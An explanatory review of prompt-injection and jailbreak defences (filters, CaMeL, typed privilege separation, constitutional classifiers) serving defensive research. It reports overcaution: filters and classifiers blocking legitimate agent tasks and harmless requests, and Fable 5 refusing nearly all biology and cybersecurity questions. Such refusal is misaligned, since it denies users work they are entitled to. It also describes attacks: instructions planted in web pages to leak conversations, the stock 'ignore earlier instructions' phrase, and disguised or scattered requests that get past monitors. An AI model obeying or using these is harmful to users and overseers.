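The DataFilter paper's description of its filter as "plug and play" is a little optimistic. The filter works poorly when the user's message is very long, so the developer has to extract the short request from it. Prompt Guard 2 can process at most 512 tokens at once, so the developer has to split longer texts. Both jobs are small compared with redesigning an agent.

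### LlamaFirewall, a filter system in use

Meta uses a system of this type in production. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe it as a final layer of defence and have released it as open source. It combines Prompt Guard 2 with three other checks:

- AlignmentCheck is an LLM judge that compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's original request.
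- CodeShield uses fixed rules to look for security flaws in code the agent writes.
- Custom scanners let developers add their own patterns or judge instructions.

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes how the checks work together when a travel-planning agent opens a review site with hidden instructions to leak the user's conversation. Prompt Guard 2 scans the page and drops it if the wording looks like an attack. If it misses the attack and the agent starts summarising the conversation, AlignmentCheck can flag this as unrelated to planning a trip and stop the agent before it sends anything. CodeShield addresses the separate problem of insecure code, which an agent can copy even from a legitimate web page.

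According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news summary of the research, Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo with ten language models. It reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7%. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, achieved most of that reduction on its own, lowering the rate to 3.3%. AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks in a private static test, with a false positive rate of 2.5%.

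The result for Prompt Guard 2 corresponds to the 81.2% reduction in Meta's model card, which Meta achieved by accepting a 3% loss in the agent's ordinary performance. Wang, Chen and colleagues got a much weaker result from the same classifier on the same benchmark. It lowered the attack success rate from about 42% to 25.9% under one of the two strongest standard attacks and to 35.7% under the other. They used a threshold of 0.5, and their choice of model and attacks probably also affected the result.

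Another of their tests ran Prompt Guard 2 on InjecAgent, a benchmark of about 1,000 cases with instructions planted in tool results. Each attack has two versions, one that simply makes a request and one that adds a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Prompt Guard 2 reduced the success rate of attacks with the phrase from 38.6% to 0.1%, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% for attacks without it. The first result is excellent for a defender worried about copied attacks, and the filter runs in milliseconds.

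### What false alarms do to the argument

The biggest drawback of a filter is usually its false alarms, because nearly all the text an agent reads is harmless. Suppose a company's agents read a million texts a day, 100 of which contain attacks, and the filter catches 95 of those attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless texts, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At a rate of 0.1%, it flags about 1,000 harmless texts, and roughly one alarm in 12 is real.

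In general, if a share π of texts are attacks, the filter catches a share d of them, and its false positive rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When π is as small as one in 10,000, f matters far more than d. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one harmless text in 10,500.

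Whether the filter is worth having depends as much on the response to an alarm as on the detector. Suppose the agents would comply with a fifth of the attacks, so that the filter prevents 19 successful attacks a day, and checking the day's texts costs $20. If a false alarm only makes a user click "continue", at an assumed cost of 10 cents, each prevented attack costs about $6 at the lower false positive rate and $54 at the higher one. That looks cheap if an attack can leak a customer's records. But if every false alarm ruins a task worth $5, the cost per prevented attack rises to about $2,600 at a 1% false positive rate. The case for filters is therefore strongest where the response to an alarm is mild.

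It also helps to use a cascade, in which a slower filter checks only the texts that a fast one flags. At 8.2 seconds per check, running AgentWatcher on all million texts would take one GPU about 95 days. Running it only on the roughly 10,000 flagged texts would take 23 hours. If AgentWatcher then wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 100 false alarms would remain. In practice, the two filters would probably make errors on some of the same texts, so the improvement would be smaller.

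### Over-defence and the NotInject test

Detectors sometimes flag harmless sentences because they contain words that are common in attacks, a tendency Li and Liu call over-defence. For example, if a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning, a detector may flag the question just because it contains the word "ignore".

They built a test set called NotInject to measure this. First they ranked the words in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts by frequency, with the most frequent word at rank 1. For each word w they calculated

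Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless texts and R_m its rank in the attacks. A high value means that the word is much more typical of attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that had nothing to do with attacks, which left 113 trigger words. The same language model then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand.

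The first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of these harmless sentences, two other open detectors flagged about 95%, and Protect AI's detector flagged 43%. Li and Liu describe accuracy below 60% on NotInject as close to random guessing, but that comparison is slightly misleading because a filter that never flags anything would score 100%. A NotInject score is therefore informative only alongside a detection rate. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model from Meta, flagged only 0.3% of the sentences, but it also caught only 28% of attacks in the same study.

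PIGuard's remedy is to train the detector as usual, then test it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or word fragment can't be an attack, so any token the detector flags reveals a bias. PIGuard then has a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens, adds them to the training data and retrains the detector from scratch. This requires no examples from NotInject.

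The remedy cut the share of NotInject sentences that PIGuard flagged from 36% to 13%, and the share of attacks it caught rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. A more conventional method of reducing bias achieved almost the same false positive rate but caught only 65.5% of attacks. Retraining from scratch also mattered, since continuing to train the existing model lowered the false positive rate only to 32%.

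Newer filters do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its own safety model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 sentences. Granite, the worst performer for which the paper gives figures, flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. ShieldGemma, another safety model, also flagged none, but when Rao and colleagues tested a ShieldGemma model on their own collection of attacks, it blocked fewer than 5%. Also, 339 sentences are too few to establish the very low false positive rates that the base-rate arithmetic calls for. A filter that flags none of them could still have a true false positive rate of almost 0.9% on such sentences.

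### Tool results, long texts and unfamiliar data

PIGuard's fix for trigger words doesn't work on everything an agent reads. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran detectors on harmless tool results from AgentDojo. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks, and Protect AI's detector flagged 30.1%, enough to stop 69.1%. The flagged results contained no instructions, and one was a routine confirmation about a password.

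Tests on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem, since Protect AI's detector flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. High false positive rates on tool results are avoidable, since other detectors had almost no false alarms on them, including both versions of Prompt Guard 2, at 0.6% and 0.0%. But Prompt Guard 2 looks for a narrower range of attacks, and in Wang, Chen and colleagues' test, an agent that wasn't under attack completed 71.1% of AgentDojo tasks with the larger version, down from 81.4% without it. That is a bigger drop than a 0.6% false positive rate would suggest, though random variation in GPT-4o's answers may account for some of it.

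Some filters also fail on long texts. Wang, Zou and colleagues compared filters on AgentDojo and on long government reports that a model had to summarise. On AgentDojo, PIGuard cut the attack success rate from 22% to between 6% and 8%. On the reports, it cut one attack's success rate only from 86% to 80%, and a version of Prompt Guard made no difference. AgentWatcher, which selects short passages before judging them, cut the same attack's success rate to 6%.

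Meta advises developers to split long texts into 512-token segments and check them in parallel. This keeps each input short enough for the classifier, but every segment adds another chance of a false alarm. A 20,000-token page makes 40 segments. With a 1% false positive rate per segment and independent errors, the filter would flag about a third of harmless pages of this length.

A good detector can also miss nearly every attack when the data is unfamiliar. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested existing filters on attacks against agents that operate websites. On one test set, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 2% of the attacks. The first version caught 33%, but barely half of its alarms were real. Meta's decision to narrow the target reduces false alarms but also makes the filter less likely to catch less obvious attacks.

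The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on text from the application it will protect. Meta recommends this for Prompt Guard 2. *CAPTURE* (2025) trains separate detectors for agents that deal with Python code, films and stocks, using attacks and harmless texts with trigger words from each field. Training such a small model is inexpensive, but the developer needs examples from the application and has to collect new ones when its tools or data change. This is still far less work than retraining the agent's own model.

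## The case for limiting what the agent can do instead

Critics generally accept that filters stop common attacks, but they object to treating a filter as a security boundary, a barrier that holds no matter what the attacker writes. A filter estimates what a text means, and an attacker can reword the text until the estimate is wrong. They would rather assume that some malicious instructions will reach the model, and limit the agent so that it can't do much harm if it follows them.

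In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C, its technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Developers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but in David C's view they can only reduce the risk with language models. An attacker who controls the model can do whatever its tools allow, so David C argues that the main safeguards should be fixed rules outside the model that limit its actions. Under one simple rule, a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person, so an agent that reads emails from strangers would have no access to sensitive tools.

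David C still recommends making injection harder (for instance, by marking external text as data) and logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. But organisations should beware of products that supposedly "stop" prompt injection, and a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

### Why a filter is not a boundary

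An attacker needs only one success. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the 1% that gets through. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300.

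The risk from repeated attempts grows more slowly than it would if each attempt were independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have given about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The tests measured the model's own resistance, but a filter's chance of failing probably grows in a similar way. A 99% detection rate is therefore excellent against people who send one copied attack to thousands of agents, but much less reassuring against somebody who wants a particular company's data and can keep trying.

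Whether an instruction is malicious also often depends on facts outside the text. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) gives the example of a request to log in first, which is helpful on a checkout page. The same instruction deserves more trust in a site's official interface than in a user review. The paper's benchmark, also called AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in which the agent must follow some of the instructions it finds along the way.

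Three of these researchers had helped build PIGuard, one of the filters they tested. With no attack under way, an agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks without a defence, 10% with PIGuard and none with Protect AI's detector. Prompt Guard 2 didn't reduce the completion rate, but it lowered the success rate of static attacks only from 38% to 27%.

A third problem is that a cheap filter is much smaller than the model it protects, so the model may be able to interpret text that the filter can't. A larger filter narrows this gap but costs more and runs more slowly. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attacker can also try to inject instructions into the filter if it is itself a language model.

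### Theoretical limits

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) study filters that judge texts by their meaning. They start with computer programs, which language models can read and write. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but add that the difficulty of detecting malware shows how hard the problem is in practice.

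Their main result applies to texts of limited length. It rests on two assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user describes.
- A filter that forbids a text must also forbid any coded version that the recipient can decode.

A filter that sees only the model's answer, and doesn't know which code the user has, must provably either permit everything or forbid everything. This proof doesn't cover filters that read the user's message, alone or together with the answer. Real models may also fail to apply a complicated code correctly.

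Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can get past both input and output filters by asking for individually harmless parts of a harmful answer in separate conversations and then combining them, if the user knows how the parts fit together. They recommend access controls, which limit what untrusted users and sources can reach.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, there are harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell apart from harmless ones. They assume that harmless prompts are varied and that there are cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computing time to solve, with no shortcut. Filters on the model's answers face a similar limit for some models and some kinds of harm, even if they run longer than the model.

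Ball and colleagues argue that anyone using a filter as powerful as the model would have to make sure that the filter itself is safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make that model safe.

That conclusion is broader than the proof, which establishes only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, for example, attackers stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical.

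The proofs in both papers concern the worst case, in which a capable attacker deliberately exploits the filter's limits. Neither paper shows how many attacks a filter will miss in ordinary traffic. Someone who pastes a well-known attack into a web page isn't exploiting those limits, and a small classifier may well catch the attack. The proofs also deal mainly with users who want forbidden content, not with instructions planted in text the agent reads. They are good reasons not to promise that a filter will stop every attack, but they don't establish whether a particular filter is worth using.

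### CaMeL: a fixed plan and tracked data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a defence that doesn't try to recognise attacks. CaMeL builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model chooses the actions and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. In Willison's account, CaMeL handles the request as follows:

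1. The privileged model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, with steps to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email. These labels, called capabilities, can also record who may read a piece of data.
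5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the address against a policy. If the address isn't a trusted one, it can ask the user for approval.

Hidden instructions in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model has already written it. They could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had no protection against this, but CaMeL does, because its interpreter tracks that the address came from an untrusted email, regardless of how the email was worded.

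The protection is only as good as the policies, which somebody has to write and keep up to date. CaMeL also has a version of the false alarm problem, because users may start approving everything if it asks for approval too often. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels, indirect routes by which information can leak despite the labels.

### Type-directed privilege separation

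CaMeL's privileged model plans without learning anything from what the agent reads. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), several of whom had previously built the filter PromptShield, relax this restriction in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. In their design, a quarantined agent may report to the privileged agent only in whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list the developer wrote. None of these can express a new instruction. The quarantined agent can also put free text in a sealed variable, which the privileged agent can pass on but can't read.

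Jacob and colleagues built three agents in this way:

- **Shopping.** The quarantined agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- **Scheduling.** The quarantined agent reads the other person's emails and returns a list of suggested times, chosen from fixed slots. The privileged agent compares them with the user's calendar.
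- **Bug fixing.** The quarantined agent reads a bug report and returns the type of bug, the expected difficulty of the fix, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner that hasn't seen the report proposes three fixes. A judge that has seen it picks one, but may return only that fix's number.

An attacker who can't insert an instruction might still get the quarantined agent to give a bad product a high score or point to the wrong part of the code. Jacob and colleagues treat this as misinformation, which their design doesn't prevent. Using the median should at least keep one hostile review from having much effect. The shopping agent also reads the rest of the product page directly, so its protection depends on sellers not planting instructions in their descriptions.

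Developers have to work out suitable fields for each task. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to settle on the fields for the bug-fixing agent.

### What the restrictions cost

The table shows how the two designs affected agents' work and security. The completion rates come from runs without an attack. *Trident* (2026) introduced the ReplanInject benchmark, which has 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on what the agent reads.

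| Design and test | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 34.1% | 0% | *Trident* |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 0% | *Trident* |
| CaMeL, ReplanInject | GPT-4.1 | About 86% | 7.4% | 68.1% | 0% | *Trident* |
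| CaMeL, AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% | Li, Wen and colleagues |
| Restricted types, shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% | Jacob and colleagues |
| Restricted types, scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% | Jacob and colleagues |
| Restricted types, bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% | Jacob and colleagues |

No attack succeeded against either design, but CaMeL in particular made the agents much less useful. CaMeL's developers reported a smaller loss. According to Narisetty and colleagues, their agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, while using about 2.8 times as many tokens. They used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which may have been better at writing the programs. *Trident* also presents a competing defence, though its developers tested CaMeL with the policies that CaMeL's developers wrote for AgentDojo.

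AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan most of the benchmark's tasks in advance. *Trident* counts 20 of the 97 tasks as dependent on what the agent reads, and Li, Wen and colleagues count only six that require replanning. CaMeL can pay a bill that the user names, but it can't handle a request to follow the instructions in a caterer's email, because the privileged model has to write the program before any model reads the email.

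The ReplanInject runs show how CaMeL fails on such tasks. With GPT-4.1, it completed 116 of 1,215 runs, most of which contained an attack. In 574 runs, it blocked an action unrelated to the attacker because the action depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract information the program needed. The attack success rate of 0% on AgentDyn is even less impressive, since an agent that completes no tasks would be expected to score well on security.

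The gap in task completion between CaMeL and the undefended agent is smaller when every run contains an attack. The undefended GPT-4.1 agent completed only 20% of attacked ReplanInject runs and carried out the attacker's goal in 68% of them, while CaMeL completed 10%. But most of an agent's work involves no attack, so users would mainly notice the drop in completion from about 86% without CaMeL to 7% with it.

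The restricted types barely reduced performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few scores or time slots contain most of what the agent needs. Performance fell in bug fixing because programmers explain bugs in ordinary language, and much of the explanation doesn't fit the permitted fields. The design is therefore a poor choice for any task where the agent's next step depends on the details of a text.

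Agents that operate a computer through its screen are another difficult case, because they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for these agents by having the planner write a program with branches for everything that might appear. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

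Even with the fixed program, misleading content on the screen could send the agent down a branch that the planner had written for a legitimate purpose, and from there to a malicious website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also finds that trusted planning doesn't prevent this and proposes additional constraints on each branch.

Some supporters of these designs accept a less useful agent in exchange for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere describing patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

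*Trident* tries to recover some of the usefulness. Its planner never reads untrusted text, but it can ask a quarantined model questions with a limited set of answers, such as whether an email contains an invoice. Each answer uses part of a budget measured in bits. If the agent may receive β bits of answers and σ bits of feedback, such as notices that an action failed, an attacker can choose between at most 2^(β+σ) courses of action. This guarantee is weak at the settings tested, since the median run used at least 19 bits of answers, and 2^19 is more than half a million. *Trident* attributes its results to hiding untrusted text from the planner, the policies and the user's approvals, rather than to the limit on bits.

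With GPT-4.1, Trident completed 60.7% of ReplanInject runs when there was no attack. In attacked runs, it asked the user for approval about once per run. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, and 4.1% succeeded if the user approved every request. A run cost about eight times as much as with the undefended agent.

### The reply from filter builders

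The main practical argument for filters is that a company can add one to its existing agent. CaMeL requires the company to rewrite the agent and then write policies for its tools.

But some limits on actions don't require a new agent. PRISM's policy proxy and Progent both check tool requests from outside the agent. In Progent, a language model writes rules for each task and updates them as results come in. *Trident* reports that on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Progent cut the attack success rate from 34.1% to 4.6%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 82.5% to 76.3%. However, the model that updates the rules reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to get it to loosen them. On ReplanInject, 7% to 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, when the user approved every update.

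Filter builders can also object that limiting an agent makes it less useful. AgentDyn, the closest thing to a published reply from them, makes this argument by reporting that CaMeL completed none of the tasks. But PIGuard and Protect AI's detector did almost as badly on the same tasks, so the argument favours only filters with few false alarms, and Prompt Guard 2 kept its false alarms low by letting most of the attacks through.

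The evidence on security is also less complete than the zeros in the table suggest. Nearly all the attacks were static, a weakness that Narisetty and colleagues criticise in tests of this whole class of defences. Their adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. However, the adaptive attack was a single handwritten one, tested on a small model, and their company builds security tools of this kind. An adaptive attacker still faces a harder problem with CaMeL than with a filter, because rewording an attack cannot add a step to a finished program.

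Limits on actions also don't prevent harm that consists only of text. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from what its system aims to stop. For example, an instruction planted in a web page can make the agent's summary misleading. The agent does what the user asked, and the user then acts on false information. A filter that scans the page before the agent reads it has some chance of removing the instruction.

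Both designs also treat the user's request as trusted, so they don't defend against jailbreaks or against an attacker's text that the user unknowingly pastes in. A developer could cover part of this gap by putting a filter in front of a restricted agent. If the filter missed an injection in a web page, the quarantined model might return a false value or a slanted summary, but it would have no tools to misuse.

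## The case for stronger filters that read the whole exchange

Many common filters are small models that learned from old attacks and read one piece of text at a time. Some researchers think these are faults of particular filters, and that a better filter can withstand determined attackers.

The main evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It built filters to keep users from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filters target universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most questions within a subject. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is less dangerous, because an amateur would need answers to many questions to make such a weapon and couldn't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

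### Training data from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generate their training data from a constitution, a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden content. A constitution for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The method has four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover every category on the list, then writes answers to them.
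2. Software translates and rephrases these texts, and puts some of them into the form of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model that has descriptions of known jailbreak techniques writes new attacks, including some that take several messages.
4. The researchers add a stock of ordinary harmless texts and train language models to separate the harmful texts from the harmless ones.

If a new danger appears, the researchers can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks. The permitted half of the list reduces false alarms by giving the classifier harmless examples on the same subjects as the harmful ones.

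Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data. The larger ones caught more attacks at the same false positive rate, which supports the complaint that many filters are too small. More training data helped as well.

Their system had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read only the model's answer, while the model was still writing it. After each token, the output classifier estimated

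p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k),

the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, given its first k tokens. If the estimate passed a threshold, the program cut the answer off.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, explained its design to them, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's estimate, they spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

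A later version, for chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The attacks came from a fixed set, though it included techniques that Sharma and colleagues had kept out of the training data. The earlier system had withstood thousands of hours of human effort but was unusable, and this usable version had faced only automated tests. A bug bounty programme for this generation of classifiers found one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

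### Harm that shows only in context

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in this design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a request through a long harmless text, where the input classifier didn't recognise them. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its answer, which the output classifier sometimes couldn't interpret without the prompt that explained the disguise.

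Separate filters score the prompt x and the answer y independently, as s_in(x) and s_out(y), and block the exchange if either score is high. Both scores can be low even when x and y together are plainly harmful. An exchange classifier computes a single score, s(x, y), for the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the prompt first, then repeatedly checks the prompt and the partial answer together as the model writes.

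Cunningham and colleagues built a filter that reads the whole exchange by giving the existing input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, the answer as well as the prompt. This required no new training method. The safeguards then used about 50% more compute, because a smaller model had previously read the answers.

An exchange classifier also falls outside Glukhov and colleagues' impossibility proof, which applies only to filters that see the answer alone.

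An attacker who gets past the filter with a disguised request may still receive poor answers. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### A cascade with a probe

Cunningham and colleagues first reduced computation with a cascade, in which a classifier about a third the size of the main one reads every exchange and passes on roughly 10% of them. Unlike PRISM's rules, this first stage never refuses anything, so it can tolerate many false alarms. The new system needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. A more efficient main classifier alone cut computation threefold, so the other changes, including the cascade, contributed less than a factor of two.

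An activation probe then saved much more, because it reuses internal numbers (activations) that the model computes anyway for every token. The probe takes the activations a_t from all layers of the model at token t and computes a weighted sum,

z_t = w · a_t + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. A high z_t suggests harmful content. The researchers average the score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. In use, they replace this with a running average, which is simpler to compute.

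Training the probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give ordinary openings high scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error in proportion to e^z̄_t, where z̄_t is the averaged score. A low score on a harmless opening then adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

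A probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining their scores worked better than using either alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes.

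In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

This takes about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The first stage is an obvious target. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in an earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that if an attacker can get the weak first stage to rate a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the strong stage never checks it.

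### What the attackers achieved

Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties of up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks against four versions of the system. They tested each attack on eight forbidden questions about weapons. Language models graded every answer against a list of key facts, and an answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk flaw.

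| System | Computation (separate filters = 100) | High-risk flaws | Attackers' queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

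Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw. No attack got all eight questions answered with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four attacks had done this against the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours' work, and one had done it against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

These tests are much better than a static set, because people could see what the system blocked and change their attacks. But the counts are so small that a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time even if the final system were exactly as easy to break as the separate filters. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat stronger. The three systems that use them had eight flaws in 993,000 queries, and an improvement that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that flaws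 are independent and that all queries reflect equal skill. Anthropic also changed the bounty rules and half the questions between rounds, which may explain some of the difference.

A bounty programme can also miss attacks that people with more expertise would find. Outside the programme, specialists with automated tools found universal jailbreaks against the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

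Strong safeguards may still make attacks much slower. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests in which the same institute broke every system it tried. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, and getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to engineering effort, since more capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. The difference in time doesn't isolate the effect of classifiers, but one would expect it if companies put their best filters on biology.

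The final system's false alarms look rare. Anthropic ran it in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, some of which may have been real attacks. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but the separate filters in the table already refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the exchange classifier. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other classifiers, a difference that can be missed in a low average over all traffic.

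### Which attacks and which developers this helps

All these results concern a few kinds of dangerous knowledge. A weapons constitution does not train a classifier to flag an injection that asks for something ordinary, such as forwarding an email. A developer could instead write a constitution for tool use, and an exchange classifier could then compare the agent's actions with the user's request, much as LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck does. Sharma and colleagues tested their system only as a chatbot with preset questions and leave open how it would perform in other settings.

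A probe also needs the model's activations. Anthropic has them because it runs Claude on its own systems, and anyone who runs an open model can get them too. A company that calls a commercial model over the internet receives only text, so it can't add a probe. It could run a separate exchange classifier, which needs only the conversation and the answer, but it would lose most of the compute savings. The model's provider would have to supply the version of this defence that is strongest and uses the least compute.

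### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that cover much more than weapons. It listed cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

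According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic sets the filter's threshold τ so low that only requests that look clearly safe get through. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score only slightly may then unblock a probably harmless request while the dangerous ones stay blocked.

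In cybersecurity, Anthropic aims to block malware development and penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. The classifier can't verify that permission. Anthropic generally wants to allow lower-risk work, such as finding flaws other tools can already find, but it blocks a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin. Even ordinary debugging sometimes triggers the classifier.

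Anthropic's early data showed a fallback to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but fallbacks mainly affect certain users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collected results from independent testers in June 2026. Fallbacks affected about 8% of tasks in a broad set of tests by Artificial Analysis and about 35% in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks. The testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Its score on GPQA Diamond was 93% when the weaker model answered the flagged questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

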